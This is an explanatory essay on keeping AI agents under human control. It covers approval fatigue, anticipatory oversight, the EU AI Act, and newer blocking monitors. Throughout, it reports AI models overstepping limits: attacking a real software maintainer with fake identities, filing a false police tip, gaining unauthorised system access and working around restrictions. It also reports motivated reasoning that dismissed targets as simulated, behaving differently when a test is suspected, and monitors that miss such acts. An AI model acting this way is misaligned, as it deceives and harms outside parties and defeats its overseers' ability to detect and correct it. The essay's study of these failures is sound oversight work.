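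The model may also not have considered the question until someone asked. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often argued badly. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants every day. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They describe this as consistent with "motivated reasoning". They also suggest that the model's training in good behaviour may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they could not test this without knowing how Anthropic had trained it.

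The replays, however, were simulations. A model that suspected this was right, whatever its summary said, and might have behaved differently towards a real person. That possibility is only limited reassurance, because the original attack in July targeted a real maintainer.

The gap is useful in practice because someone who asked Mythos 5 about the attack before approving it would often have received an accurate warning, whereas its working notes contained excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in an earlier incident at the company, because the faulty reasoning made the behaviour look justified.

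### Approving an agent's steps

Neither Anthropic's automated test nor AISI's had a person approving each step. Having a person in the loop is the strongest form of control, and many agents seem to provide it by asking their users for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such control tends to fail, and that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the task itself makes people worse at it.

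They argue that the user of an agent, unlike a bank clerk whose job is to review loans, is trying to get something else done. Each request for permission interrupts that work. After many harmless requests, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve.

The amount of information users must review makes this worse. To judge a step properly, they need to know what the agent has done so far, what it plans to do, which tool it has chosen and what that tool will affect. If a task takes 200 tool calls and each check takes 30 seconds, approving them takes an hour and 40 minutes, and the user might have done the job faster alone. People therefore look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

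The last part of the argument extends Bainbridge's ironies of automation to the skills of people who use agents. A programmer who lets an agent write code gets less practice at the thinking needed to find mistakes in it, and a beginner may never learn to find them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers train models partly on people's responses, so if users approve steps without looking, later models could learn to treat those steps as acceptable.

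Fatigue and loss of skill are separate problems. A person who spends half the week programming and half checking an agent might keep their skills and still be tired by late afternoon. The evidence for the two problems also differs. Fatigue can set in within an afternoon, and the reports of it come from people who supervise agents. Skills fade much more slowly, and much of the research on this covers people who used other kinds of automation, or who used AI to do their work rather than checking what it did. It is reasonable to expect people who oversee agents to lose skills too, but this is still partly an extrapolation.

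People's oversight of agents should be judged by how often they stop the steps they ought to stop. Counting approvals does not measure this, because a user who accepts 99 requests in 100 may have stopped reading them or may have a very reliable agent. Similarly, the rarity of changed profiles in Poland did not by itself prove carelessness. Counting interruptions is also inconclusive. An experienced user who lets an agent run without asking permission but often interrupts it may exercise more control than a beginner who approves every step.

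Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human oversight. They ask developers to build in deliberate pauses at important moments and displays that help users regain their understanding of what is happening. They ask employers to rotate the people who supervise agents, preserve their skills and teach them to recognise fatigue. Fewer, better-timed requests would probably help people pay attention. But the developer would have to know in advance which moments are important, and a public web form on a randomly selected page might not have seemed important.

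Reviewing the record afterwards avoids the interruptions but soon becomes too much work for people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 records and found three. It missed a set of records that included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

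Reading the flagged records at one minute each would have taken one person about 153,000 hours, or more than 70 working years, so Anthropic had little choice but to use an AI model to check on AI models. People still decided what to look for and could read the few cases the search turned up, but they had to trust the model about the rest.

### Setting the terms beforehand

If people cannot follow an agent's steps, they can try to control it before it acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea with the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, dozens of times an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but if she only reviews overall patterns once a month, she may discover too late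 that it has been telling journalists about unpublished work.

Baum and colleagues propose that she oversee it in three phases:

1. **Specification.** Before the agent starts, she gives it what they call a normative agenda, made up of rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions. An escalation condition says when the agent must stop and hand a matter to her, for example when it is too uncertain.
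2. **Action.** The agent works by itself within the agenda, unless it meets one of those conditions.
3. **Inspection.** Afterwards, she reads the records and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda for the next round.

Managers delegate to their staff in roughly this way, by setting goals and limits and then judging the results. But a human secretary has learned a lot from training and colleagues, and can say, when asked, whether they understand why something matters. An agent may have no such background, and a conversation may not change how it behaves. The research leader therefore has to write down what she would leave unsaid to a person, such as that she values her group's reputation more than a quick reply.

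In terms of the tracking condition of meaningful human control, the agenda is meant to make the agent respond to her lasting plans and values as well as to her immediate reason for sending a particular message. Baum and colleagues pair it with "strict moral answerability", under which she must answer for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This narrows the responsibility gap by guaranteeing that someone owes the injured person an explanation, though it does not make her blameworthy. In the case of the false tip, Anthropic would have to answer to the police however sensible its instructions had seemed.

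The paper names four places where the arrangement can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The 2026 incidents include examples of at least three. Specification failed when the instructions left out form submissions, compliance failed when Claude found ways around restrictions, and inspection failed when nobody noticed the tip for weeks. Translation presumably fails when the agent's version of the agenda differs from what the person meant.

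This proposal is hardest to apply to kinds of acts that nobody predicted. A rule cannot name an act that nobody has considered. Requiring an agent to escalate when it is uncertain works only if it is uncertain, and Mythos 5 often reasoned its way to confidence that its targets were not real. Inspection can help with later acts of the same kind, but only after the first has affected somebody.

Values are more promising, because they cover cases that nobody has listed. An instruction never to deceive anyone outside the test would have covered both the false tip and the fake identities, even if nobody had imagined either. The agent would still have to recognise that the value applied and then act on it. The replay experiment gives reason to doubt that it would, since facts that led the model to condemn the attack when asked did not stop it from attacking. The order not to attack worked much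 better, but it named the specific act rather than stating a general value.

A list of permitted acts avoids the problem if the harness enforces it. If an agent may read web pages but the harness blocks it from sending anything, it cannot submit a false tip, a purchase order or any other form, even of a kind nobody has thought of. Zhu and Cai similarly suggest that an agent running a laboratory may be trustworthy if it can carry out only approved procedures, with physical safeguards around them. But such limits make an agent less useful. The research leader's agent must be able to send messages, and a short list of permitted acts does little to restrict what those messages contain.

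### Stopping and reversing what an agent has done

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stop them and reverse their output. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act suits agents badly. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use. An agent sold for general office work could easily write to a court, yet it may fall outside the high-risk areas the Act lists, such as the administration of justice. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028.

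Gardhouse and colleagues trace the difficulty to the Act's assumptions that an AI system has definite boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that duties are clearly divided among the companies involved. But an agent's risks depend on which tools and websites it reaches. One company may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third put it to work, and each may lack information that the others have. The firm that uses the agent can end a task but may not understand why it went wrong, while the company that trained the model may not know that the task exists. Regulators, who check only from time to time, are poorly equipped to step in.

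An agent's acts can also be hard to reverse, because they often affect property that belongs to someone else. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can change its decision. AISI could end its test within an hour, but the agent's traces remained on GitHub, the platform that hosted the software project, and AISI needed GitHub's help to remove them and to notify the users the model had contacted. Anthropic could not withdraw its tip from the police website without telling the police. A law that requires a company to be able to reverse its system's output does not give the company access to other people's records, and giving it that access would be alarming.

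Some acts also give other people something they may be entitled to keep. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that ran a vending machine at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*. The agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The person who received the console may have accepted it in good faith, and the supplier of the fish will expect payment. Both matters would remain after the agent was switched off, and would have to be settled under other parts of the law, such as the rules on contracts and on who may act for whom.

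The people affected may not know that an agent was involved. Zhu and Cai point out that these people neither operated nor authorised the agent, so they need their own ways to receive notice, object and obtain a remedy. The Philadelphia police could complain only because Anthropic had found the tip and told them about it.

### Whether control is improving

The best evidence of improvement is that Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than Mythos 5, never attacked in the replays of AISI's incident. Anthropic also regards such behaviour as unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic says the models in its own earlier incidents kept to the exercise they had been given and in some cases tried to stop. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

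But Opus 5.5 may have behaved better because it suspected a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the newer models' results. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may be part of the explanation, since Opus 5.5 more often reasoned that someone might be testing whether it behaves as its developers intend, and models that reason this way generally do not attack.

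A model that suspects it is being tested can therefore behave either worse or better. Mythos 5 used the idea that its targets were simulated as an excuse to attack them, while Opus 5.5 seems to have held back because it thought someone was checking its conduct. Either way, the test result is a poor guide to what the model would do if it believed the situation was real. If Opus 5.5 also suspects a test during ordinary work, it may behave well there too, but the reason for it could disappear as soon as the model became better at telling tests from ordinary work.

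On September 28, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The replay experiment cannot confirm or correct this finding, because GPT-6 Astra recognised simulations so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left out its results.

The case for improvement is stronger for controls that do not depend on the model's good behaviour. AISI now requires staff to justify giving an agent internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can block an act while a test is running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The program blocks the tool call before the harness runs it, ends the task and alerts a person, who does not have to watch for hours or decide in seconds,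 and who learns of the attempt at once instead of months later. However, the program is built to detect those kinds of act, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did neither when it wrote to the Philadelphia police. It had permission to be on the internet and used a form that anyone could fill in.
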